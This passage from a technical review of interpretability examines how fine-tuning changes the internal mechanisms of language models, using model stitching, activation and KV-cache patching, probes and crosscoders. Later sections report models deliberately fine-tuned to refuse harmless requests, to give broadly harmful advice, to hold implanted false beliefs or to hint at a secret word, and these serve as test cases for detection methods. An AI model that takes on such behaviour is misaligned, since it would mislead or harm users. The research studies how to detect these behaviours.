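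The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that involved no training. Placing eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question raised the base model's caving from 0.22 to 0.69. On a set of questions that the model could answer either way, the dialogue caused caving in 46 per cent of cases when it was formatted as a chat, and in none when the same texts appeared without speaker roles. The base model's weights did not change, so the mechanism must already have been in them.

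Later training still usually strengthened the effect of hints. Gupta, Zhang and Jin measured how much a hint raises the probability of the hinted answer, both in models after DPO and in the same models after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The effect was larger after reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 comparisons. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights had changed 45 times less than those of its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

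To find the source of the growth, they ran each model with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the hinted letter. For hints phrased as suggestions, this moved each model 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's level, in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. In Tulu, the random sets of layers used as controls had a similar effect when they included layer 17, which holds another important head of the circuit. A second round of controls that avoided all the relevant layers moved the models by less than 30 per cent. Increasing attention to the hint only in the heads that attend to the hinted letter had no such effect in Tulu and a limited one in OLMo. Reinforcement learning apparently changed the circuit's input more than the circuit's own heads.

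These results apply mainly to multiple-choice questions. With free-form answers, resetting the circuit reversed only 15.6 per cent of the changes in Gemma-2-2B and 7.1 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, resetting random heads reversed nearly as many. The researchers also claim only that fine-tuning didn't build the circuit they identified, so it may have built something else.

### Telling the cases apart

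A change in a model's answers and quick relearning are consistent with all of these accounts. Researchers can distinguish between the accounts by intervening on the old components in the fine-tuned model.

| The old mechanism is | What its components do on the relevant text | Intervention that supports this |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | They still compute the old result | Removing a small later change brings back the old answer without training |
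| Bypassed | They are intact but much less active | Giving them the base model's input restores their activity and the old behaviour |
| Reused | They are active and contribute to the new answer | Ablating them damages the new ability far more than ablating random components |
| Replaced | They have changed their function, or the model no longer needs them | Ablating them leaves the new ability intact, and no small change restores the old one |

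The categories can overlap. A model that counts "b" by adding 1 to its count of "a" has covered the old counter but also reuses it, so ablating that counter should ruin both tasks. Under DPO, a few toxic neurons stop activating while thousands of others contribute slightly less toxicity, which is partly a bypass and partly a change in balance.

Nuti and colleagues assume that fine-tuning adds circuits, and they cite the work on wrappers and on entity tracking as support. Wrappers fit this assumption reasonably well, but the entity-tracking result doesn't, because there fine-tuning improved the performance of the original circuit itself.

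Replacement is the hardest of the four to prove, because the evidence for it is mostly failed attempts to find or restore the old mechanism, and those attempts may have failed because no one tried the right intervention.

### Where fine-tuning does build something new

The clearest cases of fine-tuning adding something new come from experiments in which the base model can't have had the ability. After 3,000 steps, the TinyStories model that had never trained on twists wrote them as often as the models that had previously learned to. The models that Aguilar trained on invented facts must have stored something that pretraining had not supplied, though they may well have used existing mechanisms to retrieve it.

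Jain and colleagues also saw an old mechanism change. Their models compiled from a program attend only to the letter being counted, so a change of method is easy to see. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, these models still attended to "a". Their attention changed only when the learning rate was higher and the data offered no shortcut. Among the trained models, those that had rarely seen "b" learned to count it properly when the learning rate was higher and the shortcut sometimes failed. After training at the higher rate, the probe also recovered the count of "a" less accurately from such models. Fine-tuning is evidently more likely to build a new mechanism when adapting the old one doesn't solve the task and the training is strong enough to change more than a few neurons.

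Longer training on chosen data can have larger effects. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tracked OLMo-2-1B into the last stage of its pretraining, which uses about 51 billion tokens of curated text. Accuracy rose from 2 to 37 per cent on addition and from 38 to 98 per cent on a multiple-choice task about colours. The components that mattered became more consistent across examples on the colour task and less consistent on the IOI task. The model may have learned new mechanisms or started to use ones it already had. These explanations are hard to distinguish by ablation because accuracy was near chance before this stage.

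## What swapping states and layers between models shows

When a base model and its fine-tuned version answer differently, an experimenter can build a hybrid, for example from the first 16 layers of one and the last 16 of the other, and see which answer it gives. Such swaps help show whether fine-tuning changed what the early layers write to the residual stream or what the later layers do with it.

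### Joining two networks

Feeding the output of one network's lower layers into another network's upper layers is known as model stitching. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced a version of it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general test. If r(x) is the state that network B's lower layers produce for an input x, the stitched network computes

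A_upper(s(r(x)))

A_upper stands for the upper layers of network A, and s is a simple map, usually linear. The experimenter freezes both networks and trains only s. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's loss minus A's own loss.

Unrelated networks need the map because they may represent the same property in different coordinates. If B represents "this text is French" in coordinate 1 but A's upper layers read it from coordinate 2, connecting B directly to A fails. A map that swaps the two coordinates would fix this. With a trained map, Bansal and colleagues stitched together image classifiers that had started from different random weights, and error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. Stitching in an untrained network raised error a lot, so the map wasn't solving the task by itself. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) stitched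 language models of different sizes from the same family and used the maps to transfer probes between them.

A trained map also adds capacity, which *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) controls for by inserting the same layer into each original model. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that a stitched network can exploit cues that neither parent used. In that case, the stitched network's good performance is weak evidence that its parents work alike.

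### Why a base model and its descendant fit together

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so at first the later layers read every feature along the same direction as in the base model. If training doesn't move those directions far, the experimenter can skip the map and pass the state from one model to the other unchanged.

The residual stream also makes a transformer easy to split between layers. In an ordinary transformer, everything that layer 17 and the layers above it receive from layers 1 to 16 is in the stream's vectors at that boundary, one per token. Replacing all of these vectors gives the upper layers their whole input from the other model. Stitching without a map is therefore activation patching at every position at once. Cross-model patching can also replace less, as when Prakash and colleagues copied parts of the entity-tracking circuit's activations into a base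 model. A model with several parallel streams, or with a separate memory of earlier layers, would need those swapped too.

We still need to check that one model's layers can use the other's states. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared base and fine-tuned states with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of states have the same arrangement. In three model families, the score was between 0.97 and 0.999 at the tokens of the text under test. However, the score ignores rotations of the whole space, and a rotation would break a stitched model that has no map to correct for it. The score also tends to be high when there are far fewer texts than dimensions, as there were here. Better evidence is that every stitched model still assigned sensible probabilities to ordinary text, with perplexities of 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo 2 and 6.0 to 6.7 for Apertus.

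### Late changes and the states they work on

Several swaps suggest that instruction tuning has its effect in the late layers. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) used lenses to decode a next-token distribution after each layer and measured its distance from the model's final distribution. In six model families, the instruction-tuned version converged on its final prediction later in the network than the base model did.

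Zhou then swapped the MLPs in a stretch of about 40 per cent of the layers, in five of the families. Putting instruction-tuned MLPs into the late part of a base model increased the late distance by 0.34 nats (a unit of information), while the same swap in the early or middle part slightly reduced it. Random changes of matched size in the late layers increased the distance by only 0.003 nats. In Gemma 3 4B, putting the base model's late MLPs into the instruction-tuned model worsened its answers to assistant-style prompts in 94.7 per cent of comparisons, although its scores on knowledge and reasoning questions changed much less.

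As Zhou acknowledges, these results don show that the late layers are a self-contained module for following instructions. When Zhou varied the window, one estimate of the base model's change shrank to 0.07 nats and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The late layers might also depend on something that the fine-tuned early layers produce.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests that possibility by running all four combinations of early and late layers. Let U_B and U_D be the states that the base model and its descendant produce at a fixed boundary, and let L_B and L_D be their layers from there on. At the first token where the two models disagree, Y(U, L) is the logit of the descendant's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice. Replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's has an effect on each kind of early state:

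Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

If C is zero, the late change works equally well on both kinds of state. If C is positive, the change works better on states from the descendant's own early layers.

Suppose the descendant's early layers write a feature of size 1 that the base model's don't, and its late layers raise the margin by 0.5 plus twice the feature's size. Then Δ_B is 0.5, Δ_D is 2.5 and C is 2. By contrast, a wrapper that only adds 1 to a count the base model already computes should work on base states too, so its C should be close to zero.

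Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the late swap added 0.759 logits on base states and 2.439 on instruction-tuned states. The difference, C, is 1.680. The late layers had less than a third as much effect on the base model's states as on the instruction-tuned model's. C was positive in every family, ranging from 1.25 in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral. The swap made the instruction-tuned model's token the most likely in 22.3 per cent of cases on base states and 51.3 per cent on instruction-tuned states.

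Zhou calls C a measure of upstream dependence, but the formula treats early and late layers alike. Written out, it is

C = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_D) + Y(U_B, L_B)

C stays the same if the early and late layers exchange roles, so it also measures how much more effect the early changes have when the descendant's late layers follow them. It shows that the two sets of changes work together, but not which one depends on the other.

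### How far the four-way result depends on the method

A positive C might only mean that the two models' coordinates have drifted apart, so that each set of late layers works best with its own states. To test this, Zhou used half the prompts to fit the rotation that best aligned the two models' states, then applied it to the other half. C was 1.609 without the rotation and 1.615 with it. This rules out a single overall rotation as the cause, but not smaller mismatches that affect only some features.

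The usual boundary was at about 60 per cent of the network's depth. Moving it to 40 per cent gave a C of 1.667, and moving it to just before the last layer gave 0.340. C stayed positive for every family at every boundary tested. Scoring all four combinations with the base model's final normalization and unembedding, instead of the descendant's, gave a C of 1.704.

The choice of token matters more. At randomly chosen later disagreements, C was 56 per cent of its value at the first disagreement. The test also measures one prediction at a time, so it doesn't show how a hybrid would behave if it wrote a whole answer. In addition, a hybrid combines states and layers that did not occur together in training.

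### One base model, seven descendants

Further training doesn't generally create a need for matching early states. Zhou applied the test to seven published descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,400 prompts and the same boundary for all seven.

| Descendant | C, in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.458 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 1.391 |
| Meta's Instruct version | 1.570 |
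| Hermes-3 | 1.646 |
| Tulu, after DPO | 1.732 |
| Tulu, final version | 2.202 |

OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, is the clearest exception. On mathematical prompts, its late layers raised the margin by 3.430 logits on base states and by 3.275 on its own states, so C was about −0.15 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The late layers had learned something substantial that worked just as well on states from a model without the mathematical training. A large effect in the late layers is therefore weak evidence about whether they need the early changes.

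Zhou trained one model further on code and another on biomedical text. Both also had a C near zero on the common prompts, but the biomedical model reached 0.283 on biomedical prompts. C therefore describes a pair of models on a particular set of prompts rather than the descendant alone.

The seven models differ in their data, training methods and amount of training, so the table can't show why their values differ. For example, the values rise with each training stage across the three Tulu versions, but each stage also adds more training.

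### The same answers in response to a new code

To isolate one possible cause, Zhou fine-tuned two base models to give the same answers in response to different instructions. Each problem's answer came in four forms: plain text, JSON, XML and spelled backwards. Zhou specified the form with an ordinary instruction in the familiar condition and with an invented code such as "::DAX::" in the novel condition. Both conditions used the same problems, answers, number of updates and LoRA settings.

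All the models learned the task, producing the requested form on at least 99.8 per cent of held-out questions. The table gives C for three training runs per condition.

| Base model and run | Familiar instruction | Novel code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, run 1 | 0.825 | 3.877 | 3.053 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 2 | 0.370 | 9.874 | 9.504 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 3 | 1.577 | 5.712 | 4.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | −4.547 | −2.453 | 2.094 |
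| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | −6.220 | −2.499 | 3.721 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | −3.817 | 2.910 | 6.727 |

Averaged over runs, the novel code raised C by 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction already activates the right form in the base model, so the new late layers can work with base states. A new code has no meaning in the base model, so the early layers first have to learn to connect it with a form.

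That explanation fits Qwen better than Llama, where C was negative in five of the six models. A negative value means that the descendant's late layers added more on base states than on the descendant's own states. This can happen when the fine-tuned early layers already bring the base model's late layers close to the right answer, which leaves less for the descendant's late layers to add. The experiment gives stronger evidence for the direction of the difference than for any explanation of what the layers do.

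The size of the difference also depends on the comparison token. Zhou originally chose this token separately for each condition, which gave different tokens in nearly every case, then switched to a shared one before pooling the results. With the logit of the right token alone, the increase fell to 2.15 in Qwen, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero, but stayed at 4.13 in Llama.

### Swapping what the model stored about the prompt

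Stitching divides a model by depth. Swapping caches divides it by position instead, so that one model's new tokens use what a different model stored about the prompt. At each attention layer, a transformer computes a key and a value from the residual stream at every position, and later tokens retrieve information from these. The key-value cache stores them so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, had a base model write answers using a fine-tuned model's cache, and a fine-tuned model write answers using the base model's cache. They used LoRA to fine-tune three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks.

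Response habits, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, mostly transferred with the cache. The base model adopted them when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost them when it used the base model's. Broader tendencies, such as giving harmful advice on many topics after training on bad medical advice, also transferred substantially. In Qwen2.5-7B, the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice 7.2 per cent of the time and the base model never did. The base model's rate rose to 4.8 per cent when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far.

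By contrast, the trained skills of extracting records as JSON and turning Georgian and Hungarian spelling into sounds depended mainly on using the fine-tuned weights while generating the output. The base model gained little from the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model usually kept the skill without its own cache. This resembles OpenMath2, whose late layers also worked on base states, although the two experiments split the model at different points.

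Loos and Eberle also extended the swap one token at a time. Most of the effect came from a few positions, especially tokens in the system prompt and the markers between chat turns. These tokens are identical in every training example, so fine-tuning may add a fixed signal at those positions that activates behaviour the base model could already produce.

The pattern is less clear with stronger training. With higher learning rates, or after training all the weights, the fine-tuned models relied less on their own caches. Some swaps also did general damage. When the model fine-tuned to parse sentences used the base model's cache throughout, 17 to 41 per cent of its answers turned into repetition.

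### Represented but misread

A swap can reveal a mechanism that probes alone would miss. Laubrock combined the two methods, asking six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. The score for each text was the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human".

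Laubrock measured how well the scores separate the two kinds of text with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text has a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, which is chance. An AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and 0.24 gives about −1. A negative d′ means that human texts tend to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts do. A bias towards one answer can't cause this, because raising every text's score by the same amount would produce more "AI" answers but leave d′ unchanged.

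Probes two-thirds of the way through the networks separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near or below chance. After post-training, Qwen3 8B's answers scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments.

Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, which would take a model from an AUC of 0.50 to about 0.41. On average, d′ fell in all six families, though only slightly in two, and it fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version. The effect varied with the prompt. Across three wordings, d′ fell by 0.29 on average, but it fell with all three in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

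The probes also don't show that the models had identified who wrote the text, even if that information was "represented", because it was available in the words themselves. A probe on the average input embedding of a chat message reached a d′ of 1.48, while a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73. The cues also changed between kinds of text. A probe trained on newspaper segments usually ranked chat messages the wrong way round, so a model that applies one fixed rule everywhere could do well on one set and worse than chance on the other.

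### Telling a changed representation from a changed readout

Post-training could change these answers by changing how the model reads out a representation or by changing the representation itself, and swaps can distinguish the two. Suppose a base model stores +1 at the positions of a true statement and −1 at those of a false one, but the position that produces the answer multiplies this value by −1, so every answer is wrong. Fine-tuning can correct this by changing the multiplier to +1 (a changed readout) or by reversing the signs of the stored values (a changed representation).

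Both corrected models answer perfectly, and a new probe trained on either would be perfect too. But copying the corrected model's statement states into the base model corrects the base model's answers only if the representation changed. If the readout changed, those states are the same as before, so the experimenter has to copy the states at the positions after the statement instead. Applying the base model's probe to the corrected model without retraining also distinguishes the two cases, because the probe's predictions are reversed only if the stored signs changed.

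In a real model, the layer of the swap also matters. By the middle of the network, later positions have already retrieved information from the text, so replacing the text's states at that depth may have no effect. The states at those later positions will already carry the change, wherever it began. Ruling out a changed representation therefore requires swapping the text's states at many layers, including early ones.

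### Where the authorship change sits

Laubrock stitched base models together with their versions after supervised fine-tuning, the stage where most of the decline occurred. The table gives d′ on textbook summaries for two 32-layer models, with the number of lower layers in brackets.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Base below, fine-tuned above | Fine-tuned below, base above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 (8) | −0.50 (8) |
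| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (16) | −0.48 (6) |

In both models, the answer depended mainly on whether the early layers came from the base or the fine-tuned version, so fine-tuning changed more than the last stage of processing. On the chat messages, using the base model's early layers again removed most of the change, but the first eight fine-tuned layers weren't enough to produce it.

The two Apertus hybrids in the table score outside the range of their parents, which is a reason not to read the figures too exactly. In one extreme case, a hybrid with a single fine-tuned layer below 31 base layers scored 0.73. As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same models on factual statements that both versions judged about equally well, and these hybrids scored close to their parents. But the models were far from chance on that task, which makes a small disturbance less likely to reorder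 the scores, so the control doesn't fully rule out an effect of the stitching itself.

Narrower patches showed which positions carry the change. At layer 16, swapping the states of the text had almost no effect in either model. Swapping the states after the text, at the positions containing the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference between the models. For instance, the Apertus base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42 when given the fine-tuned model's states there.

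In a sweep over 12 layers, swapping the text's states never transferred the change in OLMo 2, which supports the explanation that the readout changed. In Apertus, swapping them in the lower layers transferred roughly a quarter to a half of the change, so part of the representation had changed too. In both models, the states of the instruction before the text also carried some of the change in the lower layers.

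Transferring probes between models gave similar results. At the text's positions, a probe trained on one version lost at most 0.15 d′ on average when Laubrock applied it to the other. Many of those probes were so accurate that a small change wouldn't have shown, but the losses were also small on the chat messages, where accuracy was lower. At the position that produces the answer, the loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9 d′. In four of the six families, even new probes trained at this position became less accurate on at least one set of texts. Post-training evidently changed how that position represents the texts, and sometimes how much information about them it retains.

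### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every base model, a probe at the end of the prompt separated true statements from false ones perfectly, with a d′ of 4.54, the test's maximum. But the base models' answers had a d′ of only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning raised these to 3.36 and 4.54. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already answered perfectly, and post-training slightly lowered OLMo 3's score.

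A probe trained on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" may help explain the errors. When Laubrock applied it to negated statements in both of the weaker base models, it classified true statements as false and false ones as true, as though it detected only whether the city is in the country, regardless of the "not". After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe classified negated statements correctly.

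Stitching together layers from the Apertus base model and the fine-tuned model located this improvement in the middle of the network. The answers stayed good when the first 8 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, but the improvement disappeared when the first 16 came from the base model.

The location of the change differed between the models. In one test on 100 pairs of statements, the OLMo 2 base model scored 0.34 and the fine-tuned model scored 3.09. Copying the fine-tuned model's statement states into the base model at layer 12 raised its score to 2.59, which is 82 per cent of the improvement from fine-tuning. The base model's upper layers could use the new states, so fine-tuning had mainly changed the representation. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so it doesn't depend on the task being in context when the model processes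 the statement.

In Apertus, swapping the statement's states transferred at most 23 per cent of the improvement, whereas swapping the states after the statement transferred 96 per cent at layer 10. Fine-tuning had mainly changed the readout in this model. Two models can therefore gain the same ability from the same stage of training through different changes, even when their probe results and answers are similar.

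### Training a readout on purpose

Laubrock also tested whether training data can set the direction of the readout. A search of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data found 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true and none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This fits the improvement on the truth task and the decline on the AI-detection task, but it doesn't show that the data caused either.

To test this directly, Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgments about who had written German news texts. The labels were correct in one condition and random in another. The table gives d′ averaged over three runs.

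| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Other news texts | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the answers on three kinds of text but made them worse than chance on the fourth, chat messages. Probes on the chat messages were about as accurate as before fine-tuning, and at the text's positions, probes trained on either the base or the fine-tuned model worked almost as well on the other. Fine-tuning seems to have left the representation unchanged and changed how the model uses it, in a way that suits news.

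If fine-tuning connected the answer to features that pretraining had already supplied, the model's errors on chat messages should follow whatever distinguishes AI news from human news. Laubrock trained a probe on news in the base model and applied it to the chats, where it ranked human and AI messages the wrong way round. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based only on words or letter sequences predicted the answers less well. This is good evidence that fine-tuning used existing features, but it doesn't explain the decline after the developers' own fine-tuning, which training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce.

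### When unchanged probes settle nothing

Similar probe accuracy before and after training doesn't by itself suggest that the readout changed, because the model may not use the probed information at either stage. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied carries in long addition in OLMo 3 7B. Probes recovered the carries about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

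Dalton then tried to change single carries. One method learned which part of an activation to exchange between two problems with opposite carries. It produced the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of cases in the earlier version and 12.5 per cent in the final one. Ordinary activation patching never produced it in 64 attempts. The carries may be spread over more of the network than these methods reached, or the models may add in some other way. Because no intervention succeeded in either version, there is no established readout to compare.

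Swapping written reasoning did reveal a difference between the training stages. Dalton gave each version of the model the reasoning written by the others and asked for the final answer. Every version answered more accurately when given the final version's reasoning, and the versions differed little when given the same text. Much of the improvement from the last stage of training was therefore in the reasoning the model wrote, which an earlier version could use about as well.

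## Which features are shared before and after fine-tuning

Researchers use feature dictionaries to sort features into those that fine-tuning kept, added or removed. A dictionary covers thousands of directions at once, including ones nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe or a patch tests one property at a time, which the experimenter has to choose in advance. Sorting the features is difficult because the way a dictionary is trained can make an old feature look new.

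### Sparse autoencoders and whether they transfer

A sparse autoencoder's encoder turns an activation vector x, usually the residual stream at one token, into a long list of numbers, c. Its decoder uses these numbers to rebuild an approximation of x from the dictionary's directions. In a simple version,

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ c_j

Each row of M is one direction, b is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent, and c_j is the activation of latent j. The first part of the loss penalizes reconstruction errors. The second part penalizes activity, so only a few latents are active on any one token.

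If fine-tuning left most directions in place, an autoencoder trained on a base model should also reconstruct the chat model's residual stream. Researchers tested this in 2024 on Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B, each paired with its chat version. They trained an autoencoder on a middle layer of each model, replaced the residual stream there with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and measured how well the model still predicted text.

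The Mistral chat model's loss rose from 1.70 to 10.37 when the researchers set the layer's state to zero. Using the base model's autoencoder gave almost the same loss as using the chat model's own, but required more active latents. The results for Qwen were similar.

The usual score for such tests is the loss recovered, (10.37 − L)/(10.37 − 1.70), where L is the loss with the reconstruction in place, 10.37 is the loss under zero ablation, and 1.70 is the original loss. Zero ablation raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction can score high. A loss of 2.57 would be far worse than the original but would count as 90 per cent recovered. The close match between the two autoencoders is therefore better evidence than a high score for either one.

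Transfer failed in two cases. First, the autoencoders could not reconstruct a few vectors with unusually large norms, mostly at the first token of a text. These made up less than 1 per cent of the total, and the researchers left them out of the main comparison. For Mistral, training the base autoencoder on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations fixed this problem, whereas training one from scratch took 800 million tokens. Second, the autoencoders did not transfer between the Gemma models, whose weights differed more than usual.

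### One dictionary for two models

Two separately trained autoencoders may divide the same stream into different latents, so comparing them entry by entry is difficult. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to avoid this. It learns one dictionary for both models from their activations on the same text. If h(base) and h(chat) are the two activations, then latent j has the activation

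f_j = ReLU(e_j(base)·h(base) + e_j(chat)·h(chat) + b_j)

The vectors e_j are the encoder's weights for each model. The activation f_j is common to both models, but each latent has two decoder vectors, d_j(base) and d_j(chat). The crosscoder reconstructs the base activation as Σ f_j d_j(base) plus a constant, and the chat activation as Σ f_j d_j(chat) plus another constant. The original loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a sparsity penalty:

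μ Σ f_j (‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖)

If a latent helps to reconstruct only one model, training should shrink its decoder vector for the other. Researchers therefore label latents by their relative decoder norm:

R_j = ‖d_j(base)‖ / (‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖)

Decoder norms of 1 in both models give 0.5, which marks a shared feature. Norms of 1 for the base model and 0 for the chat model give 1, which marks a feature found only in the base model. Norms of 0 for the base model and 1 for the chat model give 0, which suggests that fine-tuning added the feature.

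### How the penalty makes an old feature look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty can cause a feature to be falsely labeled "chat-only".

One of them is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 whenever some concept occurs, and the concept has size 1 in the chat model's residual stream and 0.4 in the base model's. Let the loss be the squared error plus 0.8 times the length of each decoder vector. For the chat model, the best length is 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64, compared with 0.8 for a perfect reconstruction. For the base model, the best length is 0, which gives a loss of 0.4² = 0.16, compared with 0.32 for a perfect reconstruction. The decoder norms are therefore 0 for the base model and 0.6 for the chat model, so R is 0,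 even though the base model has the concept at 40 per cent of its strength in the chat model.

The other is latent decoupling. Suppose the concept has size 1 in both models. It can be represented by one shared latent with norms 1 and 1, or by two latents, one with norms 1 and 0 and the other with norms 0 and 1. Both options reconstruct the models equally well and have the same penalty, because the norms add up to 2 in each case. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and if training settles on the pair, the concept will be counted as one feature lost and one gained.

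To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues find the multiple, β, of a chat-only latent's contribution to the chat model that best fits the base model's activations. They then find β for the chat model's activations and divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In a simple case, β is the concept's strength times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. If the strength is 2 in both models, and the concept is present on a quarter of those tokens in the base model and all of them in the chat model, the ratio is 0.5/2, or 0.25. Minder and colleagues compute the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction, which reveals decoupling, and for its reconstruction error, which reveals shrinkage.

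They also trained crosscoders with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and sets the rest to zero. This rule does not directly penalize the length of a decoder vector. It also discourages decoupling, because a pair of latents uses two of the limited number of activations, while a shared latent uses one.

### How many chat-only features survived

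In Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder with the original penalty labelled 3,176 of its 73,728 latents as chat-only, meaning that the base decoder vector was at most a fifth as long as the chat one. Of these, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6, so the base model largely had them too. Fewer latents still counted as chat-only under stricter thresholds, with both ratios below 0.6 for 982 latents, below 0.4 for 201, and below 0.2 for 13.

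The table covers all five model pairs that Minder and colleagues tested. "False" means a ratio above 0.6, and the strict test requires both ratios to be below 0.2.

| Fine-tuned model | New features, original penalty | False | Passed strict test | New features, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 13 | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 234 | 97 | 13.4% |
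| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 24 | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 7 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | 0 | – |

BatchTopK produced far fewer apparently new features, but more of its latents passed the strict test. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 passed, more than the 134 labelled chat-only, because some of the 301 had base decoder vectors slightly too long for the label.

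To test whether these latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added some of them to the base model's state at layer 13, ran the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the output was from the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the most chat-specific decoder norms and split them in half by specificity. Over the first few tokens of an answer, adding the more specific half reduced this difference by 50 per cent, and adding the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. With the original penalty, ranking latents by decoder norm did not identify the ones that most reduced the difference.

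Many of the chat-only latents are easy to interpret. One activates on requests for harmful instructions, and another when the user states something false. About 40 per cent activate mainly on the markers that divide a chat into turns, which is consistent with Loos and Eberle's finding that much of a fine-tuned model's stored influence is at these positions.

### Narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK found no new features in the medical and reasoning models. There may have been none, or the method may have missed them. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because the changes are small and rare, so they contribute little to the reconstruction error, and because common shared features take up most of the active latents.

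Their version makes three changes. It reserves 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared latents and separately limits how many of the others can be active. It adds a loss for errors in predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and uses only the non-shared latents for that prediction. Its training text also includes each model's answers to ordinary prompts, because fine-tuning makes those answers differ.

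Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have particular behaviours. Two had learned a false claim from synthetic documents, one had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, and six had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice in a narrow domain. For each model, they selected the three latents with the most one-sided decoder norms and checked which texts activated them and whether adding or subtracting their directions changed the model's answers.

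The paper's method produced a relevant latent in all ten models. An earlier method that also sets aside shared latents succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four, although the paper names five successes for one of these two methods. In a comparison of a model with an identical copy of itself, every non-shared latent had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not create a false difference in that case.

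The paper's claim of no false positives is weaker than it sounds, because it uses the term for cases where a method finds no useful latent for a model, which are misses. Judged individually, most of the selected latents were false positives, since in most of the models only the top-ranked one affected the behaviour.

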